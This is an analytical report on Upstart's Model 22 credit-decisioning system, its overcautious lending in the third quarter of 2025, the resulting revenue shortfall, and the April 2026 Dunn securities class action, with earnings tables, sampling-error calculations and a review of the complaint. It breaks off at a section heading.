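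Higher conversion lowered the cost of acquiring borrowers for each completed loan. Upstart spent $48.6 million on acquiring borrowers in the first quarter and $60.9 million in the second. The cost per rate request barely changed, from about $38 to $39, but the cost per completed loan fell from about $202 to $163. Datta credited Model 22 with part of the resulting rise in contribution margin, from 55% to 58%. Contribution margin is the share of fee revenue left after the variable costs of acquiring borrowers, checking their information and servicing loans.

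Two analysts asked questions whose answers would have helped investors see where conversion was going. Mihir Bhatia of Bank of America noted that Model 22 had contributed for only two months of the quarter and asked whether conversion should rise further in the third. Girouard declined to forecast it. He said that when conversion improves, Upstart often spends more on marketing and pulls the rate back down on purpose, so it does not simply go "up and to the right". Smith asked for the two components of conversion, the share of applicants approved and the share of approved applicants who accept. According to AllMind AI, Girouard replied that Upstart had never published that breakdown.

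Without the breakdown, investors had a harder time spotting a later change of course. Extra marketing can lower the overall conversion rate, just as a more cautious model does, because it brings in more casual applicants, who may be less likely to qualify or to accept an offer. Approval rates for similar applicants would have helped investors tell a marketing decision from a problem with the model.

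### The revenue forecasts

Upstart raised its 2025 guidance slightly in May and by much more in August. The February figure for net interest income is total revenue minus fees.

| Guidance issued | Total revenue | Revenue from fees | Net interest income |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | about $1.00 billion | about $920 million | about $80 million |
| May 2025 | about $1.01 billion | about $920 million | about $90 million |
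| August 2025 | about $1.055 billion | about $990 million | about $65 million |

The May increase came entirely from net interest income, which is what Upstart earns on loans it holds, after interest costs and changes in the loans' value. In August Upstart cut its net interest income forecast by $25 million and raised its fee forecast by $70 million, so its total revenue forecast rose by $45 million.

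Upstart had already earned about $31 million of the $70 million increase, because second-quarter fee revenue was $241 million, that much more than it had forecast in May. The remaining $39 million had to come from the second half of the year. The May guidance had implied about $525 million of fees from July to December, and the August guidance implied about $564 million. Upstart expected $275 million of that in the third quarter, which left about $289 million for the fourth. In November it cut the annual forecast for fees to $946 million.

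Asked about the shape of the forecast five weeks into the third quarter, Datta said that Upstart had "relatively direct line of sight" into what would drive that quarter's results and felt "very confident" in its guidance. Datta said the fourth quarter looked promising, but the company could not see far enough ahead to include specific projects in its numbers.

The forecast also assumed that the UMI would stay between 1.4 and 1.5, that interest rates would hold steady and that the labour market would remain resilient. Upstart also expected further model improvements to raise conversion. Datta called these assumptions "relatively conservative", but they left little room for a change in the UMI. An increase from 1.4 to 1.5 raises expected defaults by about 7%. Datta said in the same discussion that the UMI was already "hovering in the 1.5 range".

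Executives described the index's recent path slightly differently. Girouard said it had been "largely stable for several months", while Datta, explaining a change in the value of Upstart's loans, said it had "drifted up a little bit" in the first quarter or two of the year. Both can be true if the drift was small, but because the model was designed to react quickly, the drift deserved more attention than it got on the call.

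### The warnings

Upstart warned investors about the economy. On the May call, Datta said uncertainty had increased and named renewed inflation from tariffs as the main near-term risk. According to Quartr, the company said in June that second-half profitability depended on stable economic conditions and continued model improvements. In August, Datta again called inflation a near-term risk and told an analyst that significant unemployment could also raise the UMI.

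The written warnings were more general. The AI Day release said actual results could differ materially from Upstart's forward-looking statements and referred readers to the "Risk Factors" sections of its annual and quarterly reports. The August results release had a similar passage and briefly listed specific risks. One was "the effectiveness of our credit decisioning models", including their success in "reflecting the impact of macroeconomic conditions on borrowers' credit risk".

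This item comes closest to the problem that Dunn alleges. Its wording could cover a model that overstates the effect of the economy as well as one that understates it. But it does not mention that excessive caution could reduce approvals and fees, and it presents the model's effectiveness as a risk rather than as a problem that had already appeared. Datta's spoken warnings were about a real deterioration in the economy. An investor who responded by closely watching inflation and unemployment could still have had no reason to expect that the model might tighten lending too much on its own.

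## Why Upstart's model approved fewer loans in the third quarter of 2025

The model tightened lending over the summer, and investors learned of it on 4 November 2025, the last day of the class period. Upstart reported third-quarter revenue of $277 million, $3 million less than it had forecast in August. Revenue from fees was $259 million, 6% below the forecast of $275 million, but unexpectedly high income from the loans Upstart held itself made up most of that shortfall.

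Upstart also cut its forecasts for the rest of the year. The August figures for the fourth quarter in this table are the annual forecast minus the first-half results and the third-quarter forecast.

| | August forecast | November result or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter, total revenue | $280 million | $277 million |
| Third quarter, revenue from fees | $275 million | $259 million |
| Third quarter, net interest income | $5 million | $19 million |
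| Fourth quarter, total revenue | about $304 million | $288 million |
| Fourth quarter, revenue from fees | about $289 million | $262 million |
| Fourth quarter, net interest income | about $16 million | $26 million |
| Full year, total revenue | $1.055 billion | $1.035 billion |
| Full year, revenue from fees | $990 million | $946 million |

The new annual forecasts were still higher than the ones from May. The November cut reversed a little under two-thirds of the increase in expected fees that Upstart had announced in August.

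Upstart earned $32 million after tax, above its August guidance of $9 million, as reported in Quartr's *Upstart (UPST) Q2 2025 earnings summary* (2025). About $7 million of the profit was a one-off gain from buying back debt. Some of the profit also came from setting aside less for bonuses, which Datta said Upstart did because it now expected a weaker year.

The model was one of several reasons for the lower fourth-quarter forecast. On the results call (Upstart, *UPST Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025), Datta said that the tightening would carry over into the fourth quarter. He also mentioned the usual holiday slowdown and a plan to charge slightly lower fees to make more loans. Upstart did not say how much each contributed.

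### The rise in the index

Girouard told investors that the UMI had "ticked up modestly in July and August" and that the model had essentially responded to the rise. Datta said the index had risen by almost 0.2 points during the quarter and that the increase had since subsided. In its quarterly report to the SEC, Upstart (2025) put the index at about 1.54 on 30 September, above the range of 1.4 to 1.5 that it had assumed in its August forecast.

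As a rough estimate, the index started from about 1.35 if 1.54 was close to its peak, or reached nearly 1.6 if it started from 1.4. In both cases, the economy alone raised the model's estimate of defaults by about 14%, which is more than "modestly" suggests.

The monthly index readings that investors saw at the time are hard to recover. Until July 2026, Upstart recalculated the index's whole history every week as new payment data came in, according to its announcement ending the practice (Upstart, 2026). In February 2026, it also changed how the index treats loans that it has partly written off, and applied the change to earlier loans. With that change, it described the index as between 1.4 and 1.5 for much of 2025, and between 1.35 and 1.45 from October to January. After ending the weekly recalculations, it revised the historical series again to fit a new way of naming the readings.

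An index reading also covers payments that have already come due. For example, Upstart published the reading for May 2026 payments on 25 June. That delay is one reason a summer rise could still affect loan offers in the autumn. Datta said in November that Upstart followed the index "with some lag" and wanted to watch the improvement for longer before relying on it.

### How a higher estimate reduced lending

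Girouard said that when the model predicted more defaults, it approved slightly fewer people, charged somewhat higher rates and sometimes offered smaller loans. Gu said refusals reduced lending the most, since applicants offered a higher rate are less likely to borrow, but some still do.

Girouard said that the applicants refused were the riskier ones, who are closest to lenders' cut-offs, and that the safest applicants still got loans but at slightly higher rates.

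The safest borrowers may nevertheless have had some of the largest relative increases in default risk. Datta said the index was only about 1.2 or 1.3 for people with low credit scores, and "quite a bit higher" for those with scores in the low to mid-700s. The index compares each group with its own default rate before the pandemic, so a group can have a high reading and still be fairly safe. Borrowers with higher scores also have more lenders to choose from, and Datta acknowledged that competition had contributed to Upstart's weaker lending to them.

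Upstart received about 2.08 million rate requests in the third quarter, a third more than in the second. But the conversion rate fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, so the number of loans rose by only 15%. The average loan also shrank by 12%, to about $6,670, so the total amount lent rose by just 1%, to $2.85 billion.

Analysts had expected $3.3 billion, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). At the second quarter's conversion rate, Upstart would have made about 497,000 loans instead of 428,000, for a total of $3.31 billion at the actual average size. The smaller loans mattered almost as much, since the 428,000 loans would have come to $3.24 billion at the second quarter's average size. But Datta said that, besides the model's caution, loans were smaller because borrowers asked for less and small-loan products made up more of the total.

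Upstart had enough money to lend, unlike in 2022, when a lack of funding limited its lending. Datta said outside funding for personal loans comfortably exceeded the supply of borrowers, and Girouard reported that a record amount of funding was available from banks and credit unions.

### Other reasons for the fall in conversion

Mihir Bhatia of Bank of America asked on the call whether anything besides the index had lowered conversion. Girouard replied that the model's conservatism was "pretty much the dominant driver" and that there was "no other factor going on". His colleagues' remarks and Upstart's own figures suggest that his answer was too simple.

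Datta had already named a second cause. Borrowers were repaying their loans faster, which is usually a sign of financial health but leaves lenders with less interest to cover their losses. For example, a lender puts $1,000 into loans that charge 20% a year, expecting borrowers to keep the money for two years on average and defaults to total $100. It collects $400 in interest and earns $300 after losses, or 15% a year. If borrowers keep the money for only a year and a half and losses stay the same, it earns $200, or 13.3% a year. It would have to charge about 21.7% to earn 15% again.

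Some of the increase in Upstart's interest rates was therefore a response to faster repayment rather than to expected defaults. If repayment had in fact sped up, that part of the increase was not an overreaction to bad economic news. Datta did not say how large that part was.

The mix of applicants had changed too. Upstart spent $67 million on attracting borrowers, about 10% more than in the previous quarter, while requests rose by a third, so the cost per request fell from about $39 to $32. A sudden drop in that cost may mean that more of the applicants are casual, although Girouard also credited selling to existing customers, who may be more likely to borrow.

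A change like this can have a large effect on the overall rate. Upstart received about 519,000 more requests in the third quarter than in the second. If these extra requests had converted at half the second-quarter rate and nothing else had changed, overall conversion would have fallen to 20.9%, which would account for most of the actual drop.

That calculation shows only that investors cannot use the published rate to separate the model's effect from the marketing's. Gu, who could see the approval figures, told Reggie Smith of JPMorgan that the fall was "predominantly" due to the model. He told another analyst that Upstart had ended up marketing to people who were a little less likely to qualify, but mainly because the model had become stricter. The model was probably the main cause, but Upstart again withheld the approval and acceptance rates that would have let investors check.

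### Reacting to noise

Gu gave the most complete technical explanation. He said Upstart had designed its models to respond to the latest repayment patterns faster than any competitor's, and that as a side effect they could be "a little overly responsive". They were responding partly to sampling error, the chance variation in any estimate based on a limited number of cases.

Suppose a hypothetical model estimates the monthly default rate from 50,000 loans, and the true rate is a steady 1%. The number of defaults will still vary by chance around 500 a month. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation in the estimated rate. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* loans, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 50,000), or about 0.045 percentage points.

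In about 19 months out of 20, the measured rate will be within two standard errors of the true rate, or between roughly 0.91% and 1.09%. Chance can therefore move the estimate by nearly 9% of its value in either direction. Comparing two months adds uncertainty because both measurements contain errors, so chance can produce an apparent monthly change of about 12% even when nothing has happened to the borrowers. A model that adjusts its prices and approvals to each new measurement will then tighten and loosen credit in response to chance variation.

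Halving the random error takes four times as much data. A lender that cannot wait for 200,000 loans can instead smooth its estimates, for example by giving 40% of the weight to the new month's data and 60% to the previous month's estimate. Over time this also halves the random error. But when defaults really rise and stay high, the estimate reflects only 40% of the rise after one month, 64% after two and 78% after three.

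A lender can also pool its data across states, basing its estimate for Texas partly on national data. This makes the Texas estimate steadier, but a problem confined to Texas will look smaller than it is.

Sampling error on this scale is plausible for a narrow group of borrowers, but much less so for Upstart's loans as a whole. Girouard said about 105,000 repayments came due every day, or about 3.2 million a month. If 1% of them led to default, and the defaults were independent, chance would move the default rate by only about 1% of its value either way, far too little to explain a 14% rise. Gu said Upstart's data was a small sample compared with the US population, but sampling error depends on the number of loans observed and hardly at all on the size of the population.

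Gu gave different answers about whether the model was reacting to particular groups of borrowers or to all of them. He told James Faucette of Morgan Stanley that the model had detected elevated risk signals "in various pockets of borrowers". Asked a few minutes later which groups, he said he did not think the explanation was specific to any segment, and described how Upstart's system could detect a shift across all borrowers.

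Gu mentioned "measurement error" as well as sampling error, and measurement error can affect all borrowers at once. If a month ends on a weekend, for example, many payments may arrive a little late, and a larger sample would not remove the distortion. The estimate also depends on how well the model adjusts for changes in who is borrowing. Such errors could explain a general false alarm better than sampling error can, but Gu did not say how much of the rise he attributed to them.

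### What Upstart changed

Gu said Upstart had spent part of the quarter measuring the natural error in its calibration and had devised techniques that roughly halved it. He expected the techniques to make the "unwanted" month-to-month swings in conversion caused by calibration about 50% smaller.

The promise covers only "unwanted" movement in conversion. Real changes in the economy would still move conversion, as Upstart wanted. Suppose real changes typically move conversion by 3% a month and noise moves it by 4%. If the two are unrelated, the total typical movement is √(3² + 4²), or 5%. Halving the noise to 2% reduces the total to √(3² + 2²), or 3.6%, a fall of 28% rather than 50%.

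Upstart did not publish the techniques, so outsiders cannot tell how much they slowed the model. Gu said the company still aimed to be faster and more precise than anyone else in the market. Girouard told Bhatia that Upstart would get to a model that was "a little less responsive, honestly", which suggests that it had given up some speed. The executives had spent much of the spring and summer promoting the model's speed to investors.

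### Was there anything to react to?

Some outside evidence suggests that the model was responding to a real change in repayments. Vincent Caintic, an analyst at the investment bank BTIG, calculated that the share of borrowers at least 30 days late rose from 5.4% in June to 6.1% in July and 6.2% in August, according to TipRanks' *Upstart’s August average 30+ day delinquencies figure corrected at BTIG* (2025). The increase from June to August was about 15%, close to the rise in the index. Caintic had first put the August figure above 11.2%, which BTIG corrected.

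But a late-payment rate of 6.2% was near the low end of the 6% to 8% range from October 2022 to May 2025, so the increase could have been a return to normal after an unusually good June. A simple late-payment rate also changes with the age and type of the loans, which Upstart's index is supposed to adjust for.

Loans from the wider market showed little sign of trouble. The credit rating agency KBRA compiles its *U.S. Marketplace Consumer Loan ABS Index* (2025) from securities backed by consumer loans. The index showed the share of borrowers at least 30 days late falling by 0.43 percentage points in July. The September edition showed a rise of 0.05 points, but late payments were still below their level a year earlier.

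Losses in the same index rose by 1.46 points in July, fell by 1.38 in August and rose by 1.00 in September. KBRA attributed these swings largely to newer groups of loans that had not yet reached their normal rate of loss. A lender that treated the swings as signs of change in the economy would have revised its outlook every month.

Several analysts asked why Upstart had pulled back while other lenders were growing. Smith mentioned LendingClub and SoFi, which had reported strong lending that quarter. Gu answered that other lenders rely on slower measures. A lender may not write off a car loan, for example, until 180 days after the first missed payment, and new loans entering the total can hide a problem in the meantime. He said Upstart's system could detect a general deterioration three or six months earlier, so it was not surprising that the company sometimes reached the opposite conclusion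 from everyone else.

This is a reasonable defence of the system in general, but it fits the summer of 2025 poorly. An early warning is valuable if trouble follows, but by Upstart's own account the index had already fallen back, and Girouard said the company saw "no material deterioration in consumer credit strength".

Borrowers could have had a difficult two months and then recovered, so the fall in the index does not prove that the earlier rise was a measurement error. Even then, the model may have responded too strongly. A personal loan usually runs for several years, and a two-month setback has little effect on defaults over its full term. A model that prices new loans as if the latest conditions will last is likely to charge too much after a brief setback, even if it measures the setback perfectly. Upstart's new techniques for reducing measurement error would not correct this. The model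 would have to assume that part of any sudden change will fade, which is hard to do without also missing the start of a real downturn.

### "Overreacting" and "exactly as it was designed"

In prepared remarks on the call, Girouard said the system was "behaving exactly as it was designed" and called the quarter "nothing more than a speed bump". Answering the first question, from Dan Dolev of Mizuho, he said of the model, "I think maybe overreacting." He later told Bhatia that it was "maybe overresponsive in this particular case".

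The two descriptions are compatible, because a model can work as designed even if the design makes it too sensitive. Gu came close to saying this when he attributed the tightening partly to "irreducible volatility in the outside world" and partly to model design and sampling variance.

Girouard also argued that overreacting was better than underreacting. That is probably true for the banks and investors that hold the loans, but a false alarm hurts Upstart's shareholders more because the company depends on fees from new loans.

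The executives did not agree on how far to concede the point. When Smith suggested that the model had produced a "false negative", which in lending means turning away someone who would have repaid, Girouard resisted. The model "saw what it saw and it priced what it priced", he said, and Upstart does not overrule it. "In our view, the model is always right." Gu then told Faucette that, with hindsight, one could call it "a bit of a false negative", although he still thought the reaction had been right in direction. (He also said that Upstart had "knowingly" chosen to be more conservative, a remark that Dunn now relies on.)

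Dunn's lawyers left out some of this hedging. The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* alleges that the defendants "revealed" that the model had "overreact[ed]", without quoting the "I think maybe" that came before it. The concession was more tentative than the quotation suggests.

### Whether the fault lay in Model 22

The lawyers also allege that the executives blamed Model 22 for the results, and The D&O Diary and the trade publication Banking Dive repeated this in their reports on the lawsuit. But none of the executives mentioned Model 22 on the November call. They spoke of "our model", "our models" and "our risk models".

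It's reasonable to infer that the executives meant Model 22, or a system that included it, because Upstart had credited it with the second quarter's growth and had not announced a replacement. But the ability they described on the call, responding quickly to the economy, predated Model 22. Gu said Upstart had built it "over the last few years". On 6 May, before Model 22 had been in use long enough to show results, Girouard had praised the company's improved ability to adapt. When Gu explained in August what was new about Model 22, he mentioned neural networks at every level and better risk separation, but not faster calibration.

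Gu made the same distinction in November, saying that the model's separation accuracy was the highest it had ever been and that the quarter's problem and its fix were both in calibration. If he was right, Model 22 could have been ranking borrowers better than any earlier version while an older part of the system overestimated the overall level of risk.

Model 22 could still have made the overreaction worse, because a more flexible model can pick up subtler patterns in recent data, and some of those patterns will be due to chance. Upstart could test this by running Model 22 and its predecessor on the same applicants and the same payment data from that summer, then comparing how much each one tightened. It did not report such a comparison on the call.

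The published conversion rates give Upstart some support but don't settle the matter. Conversion in the third quarter was 20.6%, lower than in the second quarter but higher than the 19% of the first, the last full quarter before Model 22. It was also well above the 16.3% of a year earlier. In its quarterly report, Upstart attributed the rise over the year mainly to better underwriting models, new products and pricing, along with improved marketing. The report's discussion of conversion doesn't explain the fall since the second quarter, because it compares each quarter only with the same quarter a year earlier.

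### The market's reaction

Upstart's call began at 4:30 pm in New York, after the stock market had closed, so most investors couldn't respond until the next morning. The shares closed at $46.24 on 4 November, opened at $39.38 on 5 November, and rose to $41.75 by the end of that day's trading.

Dunn's lawyers calculate a loss of $4.49 a share, or 9.71%, from the close on 4 November to the close the next day. American Banker reported a fall of 14.8%, measured from the same close to the next day's opening price. The shares regained about a third of that initial loss during the day. With about 97 million shares outstanding, the fall from close to close reduced the company's market value by roughly $437 million.

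Some analysts doubted the explanation as well as the results. John Hecht of Jefferies wrote that Upstart's account of the model's behaviour "was confusing to us and is in contrast to the overall market". David Scharf of Citizens wrote that the quarter raised questions about how different Upstart's model was from those of other lenders that use machine learning. He was also concerned that "bumps or misreads" made Upstart less certain to deliver superior returns to investors who buy its loans.

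That second worry makes some sense because investors who buy the loans have to trust the model's estimates. Being too strict should not hurt returns on the loans the model approves, but it still shows that the estimates can be wrong. Scharf's own forecast barely changed. Citizens lowered its estimate of Upstart's 2026 adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization by about 1%, from $316 million to $313 million.

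## The complaint of April 2026 and the court proceedings since

Dunn sued five months after the November results call, and most of the evidence in the complaint comes from that call. The case, No. 3:26-cv-02974, went to Judge James Donato, according to *Dunn v. Upstart Holdings, Inc. et al* (2026), a case listing on the legal news service Law360.

### The parties and the relief sought

The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* gives little information about Dunn beyond alleging that Dunn bought Upstart securities at inflated prices during the class period and lost money when the facts came out. Dunn's lawyers believe the class has hundreds or thousands of members. The class excludes the defendants, Upstart's other officers and directors, and their immediate families.

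The class period includes both its first and last days because of the time of day Upstart made its announcements. AI Day began before the stock market opened on 14 May, so anyone who bought that day may have paid a price that reflected it. Upstart released its third-quarter results after the market closed on 4 November, so people who bought during that day's trading had not seen them.

All four executives also held other posts: Girouard chaired the board, Datta was president and chief capital officer, Gu was a director, and Rapport was senior vice president of growth. Gu took over as chief executive on 1 May 2026, less than a month after Dunn sued, and Upstart (2026) quoted him in that role in its results release of 5 May.

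The case against Rapport looks the weakest. The only statement of hers in the complaint is a press release's summary of her AI Day talk, in which she called Upstart a "category of one" business driven by "industry-leading AI". The complaint quotes nothing she said in August or November and lists no share sales by her. Dunn's lawyers try to make up for this by alleging that all four executives could control what Upstart published. That allegation supports the Section 20(a) count, which concerns control, more than the main fraud count, because under *Janus*, the ruling that helped Third Point in Ohio, only the person with ultimate authority over a statement is its maker.

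Dunn asks for a jury trial, damages, interest and legal costs, but doesn't name a sum. The $437 million fall in Upstart's market value on 5 November is a poor guide to the amount at stake, because it includes losses on shares bought before 14 May and on shares held by executives and directors, who cannot join the class.

### The alleged loss

To show that the November news harmed investors, the complaint compares Upstart's figures with analysts' average forecasts. Third-quarter revenue was $2.62 million below the average forecast. The gap was larger for the fourth quarter, when Upstart expected revenue of $288 million, about 5% less than the $303.7 million analysts had forecast.

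The complaint also lists six firms that cut their price targets, which are analysts' estimates of what a share will be worth, usually in a year.

| Firm | Old target | New target | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | $70 | $45 | 36% |
| Needham | $82 | $56 | 32% |
| Stephens | $55 | $40 | 27% |
| Goldman Sachs | $54 | $40 | 26% |
| Citigroup | $100 | $80 | 20% |
| Bank of America | $81 | $71 | 12% |

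Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that Upstart had to show that its model and its forecasting could cope with "UMI volatility". This comment links the model to the cut more directly than the lower price target does, since an analyst would also lower a target after a weak forecast that had another cause. The firms disagreed widely about what the news meant. After the cuts, Citigroup's target was nearly twice the closing price of $41.75 on 5 November, while Goldman Sachs's and Stephens's were slightly below it.

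### Two days of statements

Dunn challenges only statements made on two days. Those from 14 May appear in the AI Day slides and press release. Those from 5 August appear in the second-quarter results release, the results call, the quarterly report, and certifications by Girouard and Datta that the report contained no untrue statement of a material fact. The complaint leaves out the June conference and Girouard's interview with Sherwood News, although executives discussed the model's speed at length in both.

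This could affect who belongs to the class. Investors who bought before 5 August can rely only on the AI Day statements, which were more general and, in the passages the complaint quotes, do not name Model 22. If Donato rejected those statements, the class period would probably have to start on 5 August, losing the first 83 of its 175 days. Investors who bought only on those days would then have no claim.

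The forecasts raise a similar problem, because Dunn can call only the August one misleading. Upstart issued its February and May guidance before the class period began. It issued two annual forecasts within the period, in August and on 4 November, but the second, which was lower, is part of the news that Dunn says began to reveal the truth.

### Four linked allegations

According to the complaint, the defendants misstated or failed to disclose four things:

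1. Model 22 "frequently overreacted" to bad economic signals when separating risks.
2. Upstart had therefore overstated the model's accuracy and its tendency to increase approvals.
3. The model's excessive caution was significantly reducing revenue, which made the 2025 forecast unreliable or unrealistic.
4. The defendants' public statements were therefore materially false and misleading at all relevant times.

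The second allegation depends entirely on the first. Dunn's lawyers argue that a model that overreacts must be less accurate than Upstart said. They offer no separate evidence that Model 22 was inaccurate, such as a test that contradicts Gu's figure of 171.2%.

The third allegation also depends on the first being true. But a model could overreact without noticeably reducing revenue, so Dunn has to show that the effect was large and had begun by the time Upstart issued its August forecast.

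Even a small overreaction could have mattered. Based on third-quarter figures, one percentage point of conversion was worth about 20,800 loans, or $139 million of lending. Upstart earned about 7.6 cents in platform and referral fees per dollar lent, so that point was worth roughly $10.6 million in fees. A loss of one and a half points would account for the whole $16 million by which fees fell short of the August forecast.

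The fourth allegation is the legal conclusion that Dunn draws from the other three. It adds no new facts, and it fails if those three allegations fail.

### What the complaint quotes and what it infers

Dunn's lawyers quote the executives at length, but the quotations do not prove the complaint's claims. The table lists the main public statements and the inferences the lawyers draw from them.

| Subject | What executives said | What the complaint infers |
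|---|---|---|
| Overreaction | In November, Girouard said "maybe overreacting" and Gu said the system could be "a little overly responsive" | The system was Model 22, and it overreacted frequently, including before November |
| Accuracy | In August, Gu gave the 171.2% figure and Girouard credited Model 22 with higher conversion | The overreaction made these claims misleading |
| Revenue | In November, Datta said the model's effect would continue into the fourth quarter | The effect was already significant when Upstart issued its August forecast |
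| Knowledge | In November, Gu said Upstart had been "knowingly making a choice" to be more conservative | The executives had made that choice, and knew what it was costing, when they spoke in August |

The lawyers supply the link to Model 22 themselves. Girouard said that the system was behaving as designed, and they quote him as saying "The [Model 22] system". The brackets openly mark the addition, but it settles which system he meant, a point the executives had left open.

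The complaint also paraphrases Gu in ways that make his remarks sound worse. He said Upstart had chosen to be "a little bit more conservative". The complaint quotes the full sentence once, but drops "a little bit" in its introduction and again when it argues that the executives knew what they were doing. It describes Model 22 as "plagued by" measurement error, although Gu had said there is always some error.

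More importantly, the complaint says the defendants "calibrated" the model to be more conservative, which suggests that someone changed a setting. Gu spoke of "making a choice with our model", which could mean the same thing, but could also mean that staff saw an automatic system tightening and let it continue. Girouard said on the same call that Upstart does not overrule the model, which fits the second reading better. On either reading, somebody at Upstart may have known that lending was tightening, but a changed setting would leave a clearer record of who decided and when.

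The date of the tightening matters because the lawyers stress that Upstart raised its forecast "more than a third of the way" into the quarter. That is correct, since Upstart raised it on 5 August, the 36th of the quarter's 92 days. Gu dated the choice only to "earlier parts of the quarter", and Girouard said that the index rose in July and August. The tightening could have come before the forecast, after it, or both.

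The complaint cites no internal documents or former employees. This is common in a first complaint, which lawyers often prepare quickly from public material. The lead plaintiff's lawyers usually look for former employees before they file a longer complaint. A useful witness here would have seen weekly approval rates in July 2025, or would know when Upstart chose to be more conservative and which executives heard about it.

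Some of the wording seems to come from a template for a different kind of case. The complaint refers to "false financial statements" and a "misstatement of income and expenses", but identifies no accounting error in Upstart's results. It also alleges a "plan, scheme, conspiracy and course of conduct", but describes little conduct beyond the challenged statements and the executives' share sales.

### The duty to report known trends

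The complaint also makes an allegation under Item 303 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what companies must include in their filings. Item 303 requires a company to describe "known trends or uncertainties" that have had, or are reasonably likely to have, a material effect on its revenue or income. Dunn says that Model 22's tendency to overreact, and the resulting damage to revenue, were such trends or uncertainties.

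The allegation concerns the quarterly report of 5 August, the only one the complaint challenges. That report covered results up to 30 June, but the duty covers future prospects as well as past results, so it could extend to a problem that appeared in July if Upstart knew about it when it filed. A few weeks of lower approvals might not amount to a trend, but they could count as an uncertainty.

Breaking Item 303 would not by itself make Upstart liable to Dunn for fraud. Under *Macquarie*, which was also about a missing Item 303 disclosure, Dunn would still need to point to a statement that the omission made misleading. The complaint includes a possible candidate from the same quarterly report, where Upstart wrote that its conversion rate had "historically" benefited from technology that made its evaluation of risk more accurate. Dunn can argue that this statement was one-sided if the technology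 had begun to push conversion down.

### The share sales

Dunn alleges that three of the executives had a motive to keep the share price high because they were selling shares. The complaint gives the number of shares sold and the minimum proceeds. The other two columns are calculated from those figures and the $4.49 fall in the share price on 5 November.

| Seller | Shares sold | Proceeds | Average price | Effect of the $4.49 fall on the same shares |
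|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girouard | 208,335 | over $13.5 million | about $65 | about $935,000 |
| Datta | 26,985 | over $1.4 million | about $52 | about $121,000 |
| Gu | 5,000 | over $344,000 | about $69 | about $22,000 |

The three men's sales total about $15.2 million, and Girouard's make up nearly nine-tenths of that. All three sold at average prices well above the $46.24 closing price just before the November results. Most of the gap between their sale prices and the price after the results therefore came from falls before Upstart disclosed anything about the model.

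The amounts are also much smaller than the nine-figure sales that shareholders in the earlier litigation allege Girouard and Gu each made. Dunn's complaint does not give the dates of the 2025 sales or the number of shares each man kept, or compare the sales with the men's usual trading. A judge would need those details to weigh the sales as evidence of what the executives knew.

### Proceedings since April

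Investors had until 8 June 2026 to apply to lead the case. Kessler Topaz's *Upstart Holdings, Inc.* (2026), a law firm's notice seeking clients, gives the same deadline. The 1995 Act requires the judge to consider the applications within 90 days of the first notice to investors, which meant by early July.

Little public information is available about the next steps. The Shareholders Foundation, which monitors such cases for investors, described the suit as pending on 17 June. In late July, Kessler Topaz still listed Donato as the judge and gave the original class period. These notices are weak evidence of where the case stands, because law firms often leave such pages up after a case has changed or ended. They do not show whether Donato has appointed a lead plaintiff, or whether anyone has filed an amended complaint or a motion to dismiss. The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse,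 a free source that usually records such events and followed the 2022 suit as far as class certification, has paused its updates.

The Ohio case gives a rough idea of the pace to expect. The lead plaintiff there filed the longer complaint 111 days after its appointment, the defendants moved to dismiss 81 days later, and the judge ruled 217 days after that. If Donato appointed a lead plaintiff in early July and the case moved at the same speed, the longer complaint would arrive in late October 2026, the motion to dismiss in January 2027 and the ruling in August 2027. Judges and lawyers vary a lot, but a ruling by December 2026 on whether the case can proceed would have been unusually fast.

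### Upstart's response

Upstart did not mention Dunn's suit in the legal note of its report for the second quarter of 2026, first filed on 4 August. The note describes the Ohio class action and the seven derivative suits in detail. In it, Upstart says that the remaining claims in the Ohio case "are without merit" and that it will defend itself vigorously.

Despite the omission, the case may still have been pending. In the same note, Upstart says it does not believe it is a party to any other litigation that would have a material adverse effect on it. If Dunn's suit was still pending, Upstart apparently did not expect it to do serious damage. That view is plausible for a case at such an early stage, but outsiders can learn little from it about how Upstart would answer the allegations.

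The seven derivative suits date from July 2022 to October 2023, before Model 22 existed. The first came two days after Crain's class action, so a derivative suit over Model 22 could have appeared quickly. The note lists none, but it also omits Dunn's suit, so it may not list every case against the company.

Upstart may already have hired lawyers for the case. Law360's *Brett D. Jarnette (Palo Alto, CA)* lists Dunn's suit among the cases of a lawyer at Cooley, a firm that usually defends companies in securities litigation. The listing does not name his client, who is presumably Upstart or its executives.

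In the earlier case, Third Point and its co-defendants filed their final written argument for dismissal on 29 January 2026, and the court had still not set a hearing in August.

### Other lawsuits about AI claims

Kevin LaCroix, who writes The D&O Diary, counted Dunn's suit as the eighth AI-related securities suit of 2026. Eight suits in 97 days is a pace of about 30 a year. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Litigation 2025 Year-End Update* cites a count of 207 federal securities cases in 2025 by NERA, an economic consulting firm. If the pace holds and the total for 2026 is similar, AI-related suits would make up about 15% of it.

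That estimate is very rough. If such suits are filed independently of one another, a count of eight in that time is consistent with an underlying rate of about 13 to 59 a year. The total also depends on which suits LaCroix or anyone else counts as AI-related. A suit against a lender that uses machine learning clearly qualifies, but many companies now mention AI in their results, and it is less clear whether a suit over weak sales at one of them should count.

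LaCroix puts Upstart among what he calls "AI-and" businesses, which apply AI to a traditional activity such as lending. He thinks these companies are especially exposed to lawsuits because they promise investors that AI will produce better results than the usual methods. He also notes that some readers will see the case as "AI washing", which means exaggerating what a company does with AI. In the simplest cases, a company claims to use technology that it barely has. The dispute here is over how well Upstart's model worked and what executives said about its faults, which is harder to judge from outside. Dunn does not dispute that the model exists or that it makes most of the lending decisions.

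LaCroix was surprised that the investors complained of excessive caution, because after decades of following such cases he expected trouble from a model that approved too many risky borrowers. Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) described the suit as part of a continuing run of class actions over companies' AI claims and at least the second over Upstart's risk algorithms. In Law360's *AI Governance Tips For Avoiding Securities Suits*, lawyers at the firm Akerman warned that shareholders as well as regulators now examine what companies say about AI, and advised other companies to make sure their internal oversight keeps up with the technology.

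## Were the statements about Model 22 false when they were made?

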